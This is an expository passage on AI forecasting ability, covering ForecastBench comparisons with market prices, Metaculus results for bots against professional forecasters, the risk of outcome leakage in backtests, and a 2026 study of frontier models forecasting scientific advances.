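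Dominus (2026) notes in *The copier line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A program that copied the price would therefore have matched the best of them. A high rank on these questions shows that a system doesn't make a good forecast worse, but it doesn't show that the system could have made that forecast alone.

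Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
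| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the result depends heavily on which bots are included. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company.

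Some earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters were less reliable because they came from tests on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. For instance, a search tool may return an article written after the event, even when researchers try to exclude such articles.

Alexander's next question in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) is how far this success carries over to less ordinary forecasts, starting with conditional ones. AI progress may also be difficult to forecast. ForecastBench's automatic questions cover conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, so good results on them are only indirect evidence that a system could predict what next year's models will be able to do.

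In the closest test, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, and was right 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates were also 9.5 months too late on average.

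One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would find compounds that strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific result rarely appears by a given date, but researchers did find such compounds. The reasoning was sensible in general, but over two-fifths of the test's questions had the answer "yes".

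A similar effect at least partly explains the late dates. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. Suppose a model considers 100 possible advances and correctly expects half by 2026 and half by 2030, without knowing which will come first. The test contains only the early half, so the model looks too pessimistic. To find out whether models really expect science to move too slowly, researchers would have to record forecasts for all 100 and wait until 2030. The six models are older than the systems that solved major mathematical problems in autumn 2026, and newer models may do better.
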